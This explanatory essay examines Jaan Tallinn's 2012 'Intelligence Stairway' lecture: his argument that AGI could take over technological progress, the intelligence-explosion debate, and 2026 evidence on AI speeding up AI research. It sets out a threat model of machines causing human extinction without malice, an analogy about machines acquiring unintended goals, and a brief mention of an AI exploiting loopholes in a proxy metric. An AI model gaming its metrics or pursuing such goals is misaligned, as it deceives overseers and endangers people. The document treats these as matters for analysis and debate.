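# Jaan Tallinn's "Intelligence Stairway" lecture at the University of Sydney (2012)

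## The lecture, its setting and what survives of it

"Intelligence Stairway" is a public lecture that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of the founding engineers of the internet telephone service Skype, gave at the University of Sydney in July 2012. Tallinn argued that evolution produced humans, and that human technology now shapes the future more than evolution does. He thought machines smarter than their makers could bring another such change by taking over technological progress, and that for people this might amount to a sudden, planet-wide ecological catastrophe. He saw two ways to avoid this. People could prove in advance that such machines would turn out well for humanity, or they could keep machines too specialised to take over, which he thought was more practical.

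The university's Centre for Time, a philosophy research centre, co-presented the lecture as part of Sydney Ideas, the university's programme of public talks. The philosopher Huw Price announced it to a Sydney philosophy mailing list on 22 June in *Jaan Tallinn (Skype co-founder) on Catastrophic Risk, Sydney Ideas, 17 July* (2012). It was scheduled for 6.00 to 7.30 pm on Tuesday 17 July in the Law School Foyer on Eastern Avenue, with free entry, no booking and first come, first served seating. Price posted the same details again on the afternoon of the talk in *Reminder* (2012), so a late change of date or room is very unlikely.

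### The vocabulary

Tallinn's argument depends on the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably pushes the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, with or without a mind behind it. Natural selection is one example. It produced the falcon's eye without a designer, although a vast number of other possible arrangements of tissue would see nothing. Engineering is another example, and it works much faster. In *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, the abstract for a version of the lecture he gave in Vancouver, Tallinn (2012) treated evolution as a set of competing processes that optimise for the fitness of things that copy themselves. Optimisation power is how strongly a process can steer outcomes. When a new process overtakes the old one as the main influence on the future, Tallinn calls this a phase change.

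Talking this way avoids having to settle what intelligence is. Price argued for this approach in a New York Times essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). He asked what intelligence does, and answered that it lets humans control their environment much better than any other species can. The question is then whether machines could control it better still, and it hardly matters whether they can also write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Price points out that machines already control some things, such as cars, but driving a car takes far less control than steering the future of a planet, and someone can accept that machines do the first without accepting that they could do the second.

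Narrow AI is competent only in a limited domain. Asher Moses interviewed Tallinn for the Australian newspaper The Age in the week of the lecture, and Estonian World reprinted his article as *Rise of The Machines*. It lists prominent examples of narrow AI at the time, including chess programs, Google's driverless car and Watson, the IBM system that beat people at the quiz show Jeopardy. The best chess program of 2012 could defeat any human but could not play draughts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. This includes technological research, which matters most to Tallinn because a machine that can do research can work on its own successor. A superintelligence is a machine far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

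These definitions require an AGI only to match people, but Tallinn's Sydney abstract uses "AGI" for computers already smarter than their creators. None of the definitions requires consciousness. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), the official write-up of an earlier version of the lecture, does describe AGI as machines that have self-awareness. That condition appears in none of Tallinn's abstracts, and his argument does not need it, because a machine could take over technological progress without having conscious experience.

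### Tallinn in 2012

Tallinn was 40 and had come to the subject from software. As a teenager he and two schoolmates, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu, wrote the first Estonian computer game to sell abroad. He took a degree in theoretical physics at the University of Tartu, with a thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping spacetime. Around the turn of the century he helped write Kazaa, a program that let users' computers exchange files directly. The same peer-to-peer technology went into Skype around 2003. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought the company two years later, which gave him money to donate.

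In his biography in Price's announcement, Tallinn describes himself as "singularitarian/hacker/investor/physicist (in that order)". A singularitarian takes seriously, and usually hopes to influence, the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group devoted to existential risks, or threats to the survival of the human species, gave Tallinn its *2012 Guardian Award* (2012) for his work on them. The foundation listed him as an adviser and a leading donor since 2007. It also named him as a top-ten donor since 2010 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research group around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

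Tallinn had learned of the problem he was lecturing about from that institute. In May 2011 he and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed by telephone whether the institute had produced anything useful, and both later edited the conversation for publication (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). When Karnofsky asked about specific papers and tools, Tallinn admitted that he knew little of its research output. He valued the institute for pointing out the problem of "Friendly AI", how to build an AGI with goals that are good for humans, which he had not met anywhere else. He added that the AI developers he talked to were not necessarily aware of it. In Sydney he therefore spoke as a patron who had been persuaded by the institute's ideas, with a programmer's sense of how software behaves, and he claimed no original research in the field.

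Price met Tallinn in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. Price asked what he was working on, and Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as of heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases accounts for about one death in five in a country like the United States, so the remark implies an enormous risk if taken literally. There is reason not to take it too literally, because Price published it about a year and a half later, as the opening of a newspaper essay, and added that Tallinn, by his own account, is not always that pessimistic. Price had not seen a strong case for being quite so gloomy.

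Tallinn did not base his lectures on any such figure either. In Cambridge, by Loveless's account, he claimed only that the probability of AGI was unknown and above zero. That premise is very weak, since nearly everything has a probability above zero, and it cannot justify a precaution without some account of how bad the accident would be and what downsides the precaution has. Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which Price passes on, makes more of the case for precaution. People buckle up against an accident they do not expect to have, even though they know the belt occasionally makes things worse.

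Price already knew the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines at some point take over the job of improving machines and humans fall far behind. He traces it to the statistician I. J. Good. In the taxi, he was struck by meeting someone who found the idea urgent and who came from the software business rather than from philosophy. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had long warned about the dangers of new technology, especially biotechnology. Price brought Tallinn and Rees together, and the three set about founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

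The Sydney announcement describes Tallinn as a co-founder of that centre, though it was still being planned when he spoke in July. In November 2012, CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* still described the three founders as proposing a new centre, and Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) gave the following year as the planned launch. The Future of Life Institute, the American organisation Tallinn also helped to found, followed in 2014.

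### Cambridge and Vancouver

The Sydney lecture was at least the third time that year that Tallinn had presented the stairway. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, or CSaP (2012), hosted him as its first Distinguished Lecturer of 2012, on 1 February at Corpus Christi College, and filled every place in advance. The journalist John Naughton attended, expecting a talk about internet telephony. *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?*, a post on his blog Memex, describes a staircase that began with self-replicating matter and climbed through evolution, humans and technology to AGI and beyond. Naughton found Tallinn entertaining but was unconvinced, and could not follow the reasoning from very clever machines to an environmental catastrophe. Naughton writes about technology for a living, so his difficulty probably reflects how Tallinn explained that step and not just inexperience with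 the subject.

Two weeks later, on 16 February, Tallinn gave the lecture at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, in a physics institute's series of public talks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given the talk before his, and a panel discussion followed. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Impressions from a panel discussion on AGI*, is almost certainly about that panel, since it describes Tallinn and Aaronson on stage with the physicist Don Eigler. According to the attendee who wrote it, Tallinn wanted research into making AGI friendly to be as urgent as research into AGI itself. Aaronson guessed that an AGI capable of runaway self-improvement was about 10,000 years off. He thought friendliness was an even harder problem than AGI, and saw little use in spending much effort on it before anyone understood AGI better. Eigler expected progress in computer chips to level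 off before AGI arrived. He thought chips could become a thousand to ten thousand times more complex without any new scientific breakthrough, which would take another thirty to fifty years at the pace of the time.

The three abstracts differ, so the lecture in one city is imperfect evidence of what Tallinn said in another. The Cambridge abstract mentions "potential solutions" without naming any and does not mention a catastrophe, though Loveless's report shows that Tallinn spoke of one there. The later Vancouver abstract includes both the catastrophe and two remedies, and the Sydney abstract follows the same plan at greater length. In both, Tallinn ranks limits on AI ahead of Friendly AI as the more pragmatic choice. Yet the LessWrong attendee remembered him on the panel as an advocate of friendliness research. He may well have wanted both, but a reader who had only the panel report would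 misunderstand which remedy he was recommending.

### The surviving record

The best evidence for the Sydney lecture is the abstract that Price circulated. It sets out the order of the argument and the choice between the remedies. Some of its wording is careful, such as the statement that the intelligence explosion "might" show itself as a catastrophe. But the abstract is an advertisement written more than three weeks before the event, so it cannot show whether Tallinn kept to the plan. It also contains none of his examples and no estimate of when AGI might arrive.

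Other notices of the evening add little. The entry on the website of CSER, the Cambridge centre, is only two sentences long. A video titled "Jaan Tallinn on the Intelligence Stairway" went up on YouTube on 19 July 2012. That date and Price's announcement establish that the lecture took place in 2012, although it is sometimes wrongly dated to 2015. At the end of July, *Jaan Tallinn On The Intelligence Stairway* (33rd Square, 2012) called the talk brilliant but otherwise repeated the abstract, so it is not independent evidence of what Tallinn said. In Concrete Playground's event listing, *Intelligence Stairway*, the first remedy becomes a hope that robots will obey Asimov's Three Laws, the rules that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. Nothing in the abstract supports this, as Tallinn's remedy called for a proof. The listing's writer seems to have substituted the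 closest idea that a general reader would recognise.

Moses's interview is much more detailed, but it can't stand in for the lecture. In it Tallinn compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, who are losing their forests to a cleverer species that bears them no ill will, and he asks how anyone would turn off a machine smarter than themselves. A partial repost, EWR's *Rise of the machines* (2012), is dated 19 July, which places the interview in the same week as the lecture. The interview is therefore good evidence of what Tallinn thought that week, but it doesn't establish that he mentioned gorillas in the Law School Foyer. Moses's paraphrases also need some care. He has Tallinn saying that an "intelligence explosion" is already under way and ties it to advances in neuroscience, whereas in the abstract the explosion lies in the future and AGI drives it. Tallinn also discussed the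 risks of AI on New Zealand radio on 30 July, but the programme's listing, RNZ's *Feature Guest* (2012), gives only the subject.

Loveless and Naughton describe a lecture that Tallinn actually delivered, but it was in Cambridge, five months before Sydney and to a different audience. Loveless is also not always reliable on the argument. She reports that he called an ecological catastrophe "almost inevitable" once a machine controls its own destiny, which is far stronger than the "might" in the Sydney abstract. She also places the handover from evolution to human technology in the near future, whereas in both the Cambridge and Sydney abstracts it has largely happened already. Tallinn may have spoken more loosely than he wrote, or Loveless, then a policy intern at the centre, may have condensed his argument too much.

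No record of the Sydney questions and answers has been found. Loveless says only that the Cambridge session was lively, with questions ranging from the philosophical to the practical, scientific and political. Naughton remembered two sceptics there. One, who was almost derisive, did not accept Tallinn's account of progress in computing, which relied heavily on chess, and thought he had made far too much of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as a sign that computers were coming to understand people. The other, whom Naughton took for an economist, doubted that computers would ever understand context and concluded that the only precaution needed was to make sure they never did.

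## How one process produces a stronger successor

### The steps and their dates

The stairway begins about 4 billion years ago, when physical systems that could copy themselves first appeared on Earth. Tallinn gives that date in the Vancouver abstract and in the Cambridge abstract on CSaP's website. These systems evolved because their copies differed and some left more copies than others. Evolution eventually produced humans, about 100,000 years ago according to the Sydney abstract that Price circulated. (The oldest known fossils of Homo sapiens are about 300,000 years old, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.) Humans then developed technology, which may one day produce AGI.

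In the staircase Naughton described on Memex, humans come third, after self-replication and evolution. Loveless also puts them third. The Sydney abstract counts only the things that shape the future, which it lists as evolution, human-driven technology and AGI. The difference is mostly in how the steps are counted. In his Vancouver abstract, Tallinn treats humans and technology as one step, since he says humans exceed evolution "through technology". That seems right, because a human with no tools or language steers the future about as much as any other large ape does.

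Loveless's disagreement with the abstracts over timing matters more. If technology had not yet taken over from evolution, as in her account, Tallinn would have no completed takeover to cite as evidence and would be supporting one forecast with another. None of the abstracts dates the phase change. It must have come well after the first humans, because humans lived as scattered hunters and gatherers for most of their history. Even so, the whole human period is only about one part in 40,000 of the time since the first replicators.

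### Measuring optimisation power

Tallinn's abstracts say that humans have more optimisation power than evolution, but they give no way of measuring it. Yudkowsky had proposed one in two essays, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by how well they satisfy the process's preferences. For evolution, "preferences" just means that it favours whatever copies itself best. Then count the outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached:

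optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible designs for a pump and an engineer finds the best one. Only one design is at least that good, so the engineer has exerted log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. Settling for the 64th best would have taken only log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits, and the worst design would have taken zero. Each extra bit halves the fraction of designs that are at least as good as the one found, so 20 bits corresponds to a fraction of about one in a million.

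Real outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, replaces the count with the probability of a result this good if the optimiser had done nothing. A result with a one-in-four chance of happening anyway counts as 2 bits of optimisation. Choosing what would have happened by default is difficult. A commenter on the review points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so getting the same taco can take very different amounts of optimisation.

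The measure also leaves out the resources a search uses, so a search that tries every possibility gets a perfect score however long it takes. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and he calls intelligence "efficient optimization". By that standard he thinks evolution is stupid, even though humans can't yet build a butterfly. The butterfly is a problem for Tallinn's claim because, although humans are plainly far ahead of evolution on speed and efficiency, it is much less clear that they are ahead on the total improbability of what they have made. Yudkowsky accepts that exact figures can't be calculated outside small, formal problems.

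No surviving text shows Tallinn using this formula, though he very probably knew it. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across Yudkowsky's work in 2007, wrote a program to collect his articles and spent most of a year reading them. He told Edge in 2015 that he had started by absorbing other people's arguments about existential risk and "repackaging them in my own words".

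The measure also shows an ability to control the future, as Tallinn wants it to, only when the optimisation power works across many domains. A chess program can find moves that are one in many billions, but it controls nothing except the board. The same condition applies to the Cambridge abstract's inference from optimisation power to "hence, the ability to control the future".

### How brains overtook natural selection

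Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) fills this gap with an account of why humans overtook evolution when other animals with brains did not. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can work out how to build the other's. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Animal brains therefore lacked generality, the ability to produce a wide range of things, and their results did not accumulate. Evolution had both advantages. It produced eyes, wings and immune systems, and it stored each improvement in genes, so later improvements could build on it.

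Humans can also make things that no ancestor made and pass on their skills, and they do both much faster than natural selection. Language and writing pass skills on without any change in the genes. Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything at all and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

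This also explains how a weak process can make something stronger than itself. Natural selection required no understanding of thinking. Over a very long time, it kept brains that worked slightly better than their rivals, until some of them could do their own searching.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of the abstracts sets out every step of the reasoning. Put together, they give something like this:

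1. Evolution is an optimisation process, and before humans it was the main shaper of the future of life on Earth.
2. Evolution produced humans, whose optimisation power, working through technology, is greater than evolution's.
3. Technological progress has therefore largely replaced evolution as the main shaper of the future.
4. Technological progress may produce AGI, whose optimisation power would be greater than that of humans.
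5. AGI would then replace human-driven technology, much as technology replaced evolution.

Tallinn poses the last step as a question, and the rest of the Sydney abstract follows only "if the answer is yes". One sentence in the abstract is less careful, describing a pattern in which "we produce machines" with more control over the future than the process that produced them, as if the next step had already happened. The Cambridge version states his view better because it refers to optimisation processes producing agents, which leaves open whether that step has happened.

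Evolution also gives some support to the possibility of AGI. If an unguided process could produce general intelligence, then general intelligence is physically possible, and engineers have an example to study. This does not establish how hard AGI would be to build.

### Evolution without aims

Evolution has no aims, so it may seem wrong to say that it controls anything. A gene spreads because it worked in past conditions, which may not last, and Yudkowsky notes that gene pools can evolve to extinction. He also describes a case in which gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A. The population keeps cycling through the same variants, so it makes no sense to talk of optimisation. A single direction is even harder to find when evolving species compete. Selection makes both cheetahs and gazelles faster, and neither gains much on the other.

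Steering doesn't require a mind. Tallinn's example in Popular Science is a thermostat, which nobody thinks is conscious but which is a nuisance to anyone in a room set to 30 below zero. Yudkowsky's test for steering is whether someone can predict a process better from its apparent target than by tracing each step. Evolution often passes this test. If a poison kills most of a large insect population every year, a biologist can predict that resistance will probably spread without knowing which mutation will cause it.

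This is enough to defend the claim that evolution shaped the future, which is all the first premise needs, but not to show that evolution controlled it in the ordinary sense. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one researcher separates optimisation from agency. An agent weighs uncertain outcomes before it acts, while natural selection only generates mutations, some of which die out. On this view, the step from evolution to humans introduced planning, and the step from humans to AGI would produce better planners. The two steps are less alike than the picture of a staircase suggests, so confidence about one gives less support for confidence about the other.

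### Antibiotic resistance

Evolution still outpaces human design in some areas. Bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs people design to kill them, and about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* used 520 million records and bacterial samples to model the toll. According to *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, the study attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 directly to resistance and linked 4.71 million to it. Directly attributable deaths could reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 if nothing changes.

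This has happened despite efforts to prevent it. Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026) reports that resistant infections from Klebsiella pneumoniae, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72 per cent between 2019 and 2025, although the target was a 5 per cent reduction.

Tallinn's wording allows for this, since he says only that technology has "largely" replaced evolution as the "main" shaper. He could add that bacteria are evolving resistance to these drugs because humans use them, so technology is setting the direction of their evolution. Medicine has also had some success, with deaths from resistance among children under five falling by more than half between 1990 and 2021, largely because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care.

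The reply works, but the comparison depends heavily on what one counts. Technology has more influence on land use, the climate and which large animals survive. Evolution may well still change more organisms each year, or produce more new biochemistry, so the word "arguably" in the Cambridge abstract is justified. Evolution also continued after humans overtook it. If the pattern held, human activity could likewise continue after AGI, though the pattern doesn't indicate under what conditions.

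### How much past transitions prove

The stairway may contain only one example of an optimiser producing a stronger optimiser, which is too few to establish a pattern. The first replicators did not arise from an earlier optimisation process. In an otherwise very similar story of successive eras, *what is the singularity summit* says that natural selection "emerged by coincidence". The rise of evolution therefore does not count as an example, which leaves evolution producing humans.

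The economist Robin Hanson made the best case for reasoning from past transitions, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He compared how long the human population, and later the world economy, took to double in each era: about 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years among farmers, and 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate rose roughly 250-fold with the change to farming and 60-fold with the change to industry, and each change took less time than a single doubling in the era before. A third change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which is faster than his own figures imply.) He thought it foolish either to be confident that the pattern would continue or to ignore it.

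Hanson's evidence can't simply be added to Tallinn's, because farming and industry both fall within the human step of the stairway and neither involved a new kind of optimiser. Hanson also suggests two earlier transitions, one beginning with the first animals, but calls them very speculative.

Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, objects to a similar forecasting model because it rests on "just two particular transitions in all of human history". He suspects that people call them phase shifts to persuade themselves that some law is behind them. The same objection applies to Tallinn's "phase change". Physicists can predict when water will freeze because they have seen it freeze many times and know why it does. The forecaster Ege Erdil replied to Holtz that nobody is entitled to assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. That is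 fair, but it supports keeping an open mind about a transition more than expecting one.

Yudkowsky himself objected to this kind of reasoning in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), part of a debate with Hanson. He disliked grouping such different events under one heading and expecting the next to resemble the last, and wanted a causal explanation instead. Tallinn had come to a similar view by 2015, when he told Edge that reasoning by metaphor is quick but imprecise and that unprecedented risks call for reasoning from first principles.

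The stairway is more convincing as an example than as evidence of a trend. One case is enough to show that a process can produce something that steers the future better than the process itself does, so nobody can dismiss AGI on the ground that a creation must be weaker than its creator. But Tallinn needs a separate argument about what machines would be able to do, especially once they could do research, to estimate how likely AGI is or when it would arrive.

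### What happened to evolution's goal

The human case also has an implication about goals. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet hundreds of millions of them use contraception. They know that sex evolved for reproduction and choose to prevent pregnancy.

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes hypothetical people who care only about reproduction. They would eat because they had worked out that having children requires food, and would refuse sweets as soon as sweets got in the way. But a mind that reasons like this is hard to build, and even biologists have difficulty tracing the links between behaviour and reproductive success. Natural selection instead favoured simpler drives, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which usually led to surviving children in the conditions of the time. Technology then changed those conditions, and people who still had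 the same drives became able to satisfy them without reproducing.

By analogy, a machine might do what its developers wanted throughout its training and turn out to have goals that only happened to agree with theirs. The wiki page *Evolution* lists this among the standard uses of the comparison in writing about AI risk. The argument is part of the wider debate, and no surviving source records Tallinn mentioning contraception in the Sydney lecture. The closest remark is in Naughton's report from Cambridge, where Tallinn called the human brain evolution's biggest mistake because it let people divert the natural course of things.

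The analogy is limited because engineers can at least try to find and correct the wrong goals in a machine, whereas evolution had no such way to correct a brain. Humans may also still be evolving in response to contraception. If the wish for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants, and the wish should spread over enough generations. But technology is changing far too quickly for this to help much.

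The example also doesn't show which goals a machine would have instead. *The Selfish Machine* describes the view of the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that machines will not develop a human-like drive for dominance, because natural selection did not make them. They may be right, but if a product need not share its maker's goals, a machine that lacks one bad human motive will not necessarily have good ones.

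## Why machines that do research could end in catastrophe

Tallinn gave most of his reasons for expecting machines to overtake people in Moses's interview, which Estonian World reprinted. The first four steps of the argument come from there:

1. Human brains consist of atoms, and atoms obey simple physical laws, so nothing in principle stops a computer from doing whatever a person can do.
2. Computers already dominate humans in chess and some other domains, which is evidence that they could also become better programmers.
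3. Software drives most technological progress.
4. Computers that can program will therefore take over technological progress.

In the Sydney abstract that Price circulated, Tallinn starts where AGI has already replaced people as the driver of progress, and he adds two steps:

5. Progress driven by AGI becomes an "intelligence explosion".
6. The explosion might show itself as a sudden global ecological catastrophe.

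He gives no reason for the sixth step in the abstract. His reason is in the interview, where he talks about gorillas.

### From chess to programming

The first step is hard to reject for anyone who thinks the mind depends on the brain and that a computer could calculate whatever a brain does, given enough time. But like the example of evolution, this step shows only that such a machine is possible.

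Chess is weak evidence for the second step. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and get immediate feedback on which changes improve its play. Software is often harder to judge, because the programmer must first work out what the customer wants. Tallinn claimed only that computers could "in principle" be better programmers, and the chess example doesn't support a much stronger claim.

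The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard Tallinn speak at a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 and responded on her blog the next day, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). By her account, he had no doubt that people would create a superior AI in the near future, a much bolder claim than the one he made in Cambridge a few months later. She expected it to take longer. She thought the difficult part was building something that would run as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works, rather than matching the brain's number of neurons and connections. One of her readers replied that learning needn't take long for a machine that can absorb Wikipedia in seconds. The reader was closer to the truth, since the leading AI systems of 2026 learned much of what they know from text, without a body.

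Programming has gone much as Tallinn expected. At Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes as of September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

The third step is an exaggeration if it covers all technology, because somebody still has to grow the cells for a new drug or pour the concrete for a power station. It is most accurate for AI research, where most experiments are programs running on many chips, so machines that can program would probably take over that field first, if they can take over any.

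### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good gave the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design even better ones. Good concluded that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they ever needed to make.

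Whether this produces an explosion depends on how long each generation takes to build the next. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the one before, and the first takes 12 months to build its successor. If every later generation also takes 12 months, capability doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each takes half as long as the last, the times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, which never add up to more than 24 months, so growth would run into some physical limit within two years. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intervals get longer and growth slows, even though machines are still improving machines.

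Tallinn left out the third case when he explained the idea in 2026 to Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold. He said any process that feeds back into its own speed grows exponentially, and gave the spread of a virus as an example. But an epidemic slows once the virus starts running out of people to infect.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding bases his objection on limits of this kind. His *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel already worked as a self-improving superintelligence. Its teams of people and computers designed faster chips, which went into the computers that helped design the next ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main bottleneck to better machines. Even if they were, he argues, a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting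 for more hardware and energy, which take the whole economy to produce. Many machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. Computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined a little.

Huxiu's article supports a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far the slow parts of a job hold back the whole:

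overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI does nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09)). If AI does that nine-tenths instantly, the job still goes only ten times as fast, because the last tenth takes as long as before. Training a large model takes months and a huge amount of electricity, and adding capacity means waiting years for chips and buildings.

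Intel is a fair counterexample to the idea that any feedback loop must explode, but people remained a slow part of every cycle there. Good's argument is about machines taking over the remaining human work too, which would raise both p and the ceiling. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI research into one, leaving everybody else very little time to react. Better software can also get more out of existing chips, so AI research might speed up a great deal before the wider economy did.

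Vinding's limits are therefore mainly reasons to doubt that the change would be sudden. Gorillas lost their forests even though there was no explosion in human intelligence and human brains hardly changed during that time.

### AI research in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, help its researchers. In October the agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole increase.

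The averages also cover very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers its users. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they were asked about from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

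Google DeepMind's figures show that AI can write most of the code and still be far from making progress on its own. AI completed 91.3 per cent of the code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code into the shared codebase counted as fully autonomous. The other 88.1 per cent needed people to set the direction, correct mistakes or rewrite important parts. Huxiu explains that a request counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A request could therefore count as autonomous even if someone stepped in twice, while one that took three short corrections was grouped with one that an engineer largely rewrote. The 88.1 per cent figure shows that people were still involved in most requests, but it is a poor measure of how much work they did.

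Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By then Google had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs by itself. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, with people keeping oversight. That is compatible with the 88 per cent but harder to reconcile with the report of no significant speed-up. The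 October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was giving his view in a press interview.

Evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next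 year.

This is some evidence against Vinding's expectation that hardware would become the constraint soon after programmers stopped being one. But a year is short, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same work. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling of speed at one company is weak evidence for that date, and Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

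Checking the results may be the hardest human job to automate. A computer can verify a proof or a won game, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a new research direction is good. Huxiu's article warns that an AI graded on a substitute measure will exploit loopholes in the measure while its real ability gets worse. Even in mathematics, where checking is easiest, OpenAI had to withdraw three AI-produced manuscripts in October after a sign error, and it revised fourteen others the same day.

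The evidence supports Tallinn on programming and partly supports his fourth step. Machines write most of the code at one leading laboratory and probably speed up research at another, but they had not replaced people as the drivers of AI research by the end of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

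### Gorillas and the word "ecological"

In Cambridge, Naughton could not see how very clever machines would lead to an environmental catastrophe. Tallinn's explanation is a comparison with gorillas, which he made to Moses. He expected gorillas to go extinct because people, as the dominant species, rearrange the environment for their own purposes, replacing forests with cities. A machine much better than people at controlling the future could likewise rearrange the environment for its own purposes and drive people extinct.

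Tallinn calls the catastrophe ecological. Humans need breathable air, farmland and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and a machine needs none of these. He said he didn't want a superintelligence to start "terraforming projects", meaning changes to the planet's atmosphere or soil. If such a project made the Earth better for running computers but worse for growing food, people would die even if the machine wasn't hostile to them.

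The comparison explains how harm could happen without malice, but not how likely it is, because developers can try to design machines to look after people, and nobody designed humans to do that for gorillas.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

Hossenfelder thought a truly intelligent machine would not need much persuading. Even humans try to prevent the extinction of other species, she wrote, and it doesn't take great intelligence to see that life is precious, because it takes time and resources to create. In her view, people destroy life through negligence or stupidity. She therefore advised anyone who wanted to survive an AI to make it really intelligent.

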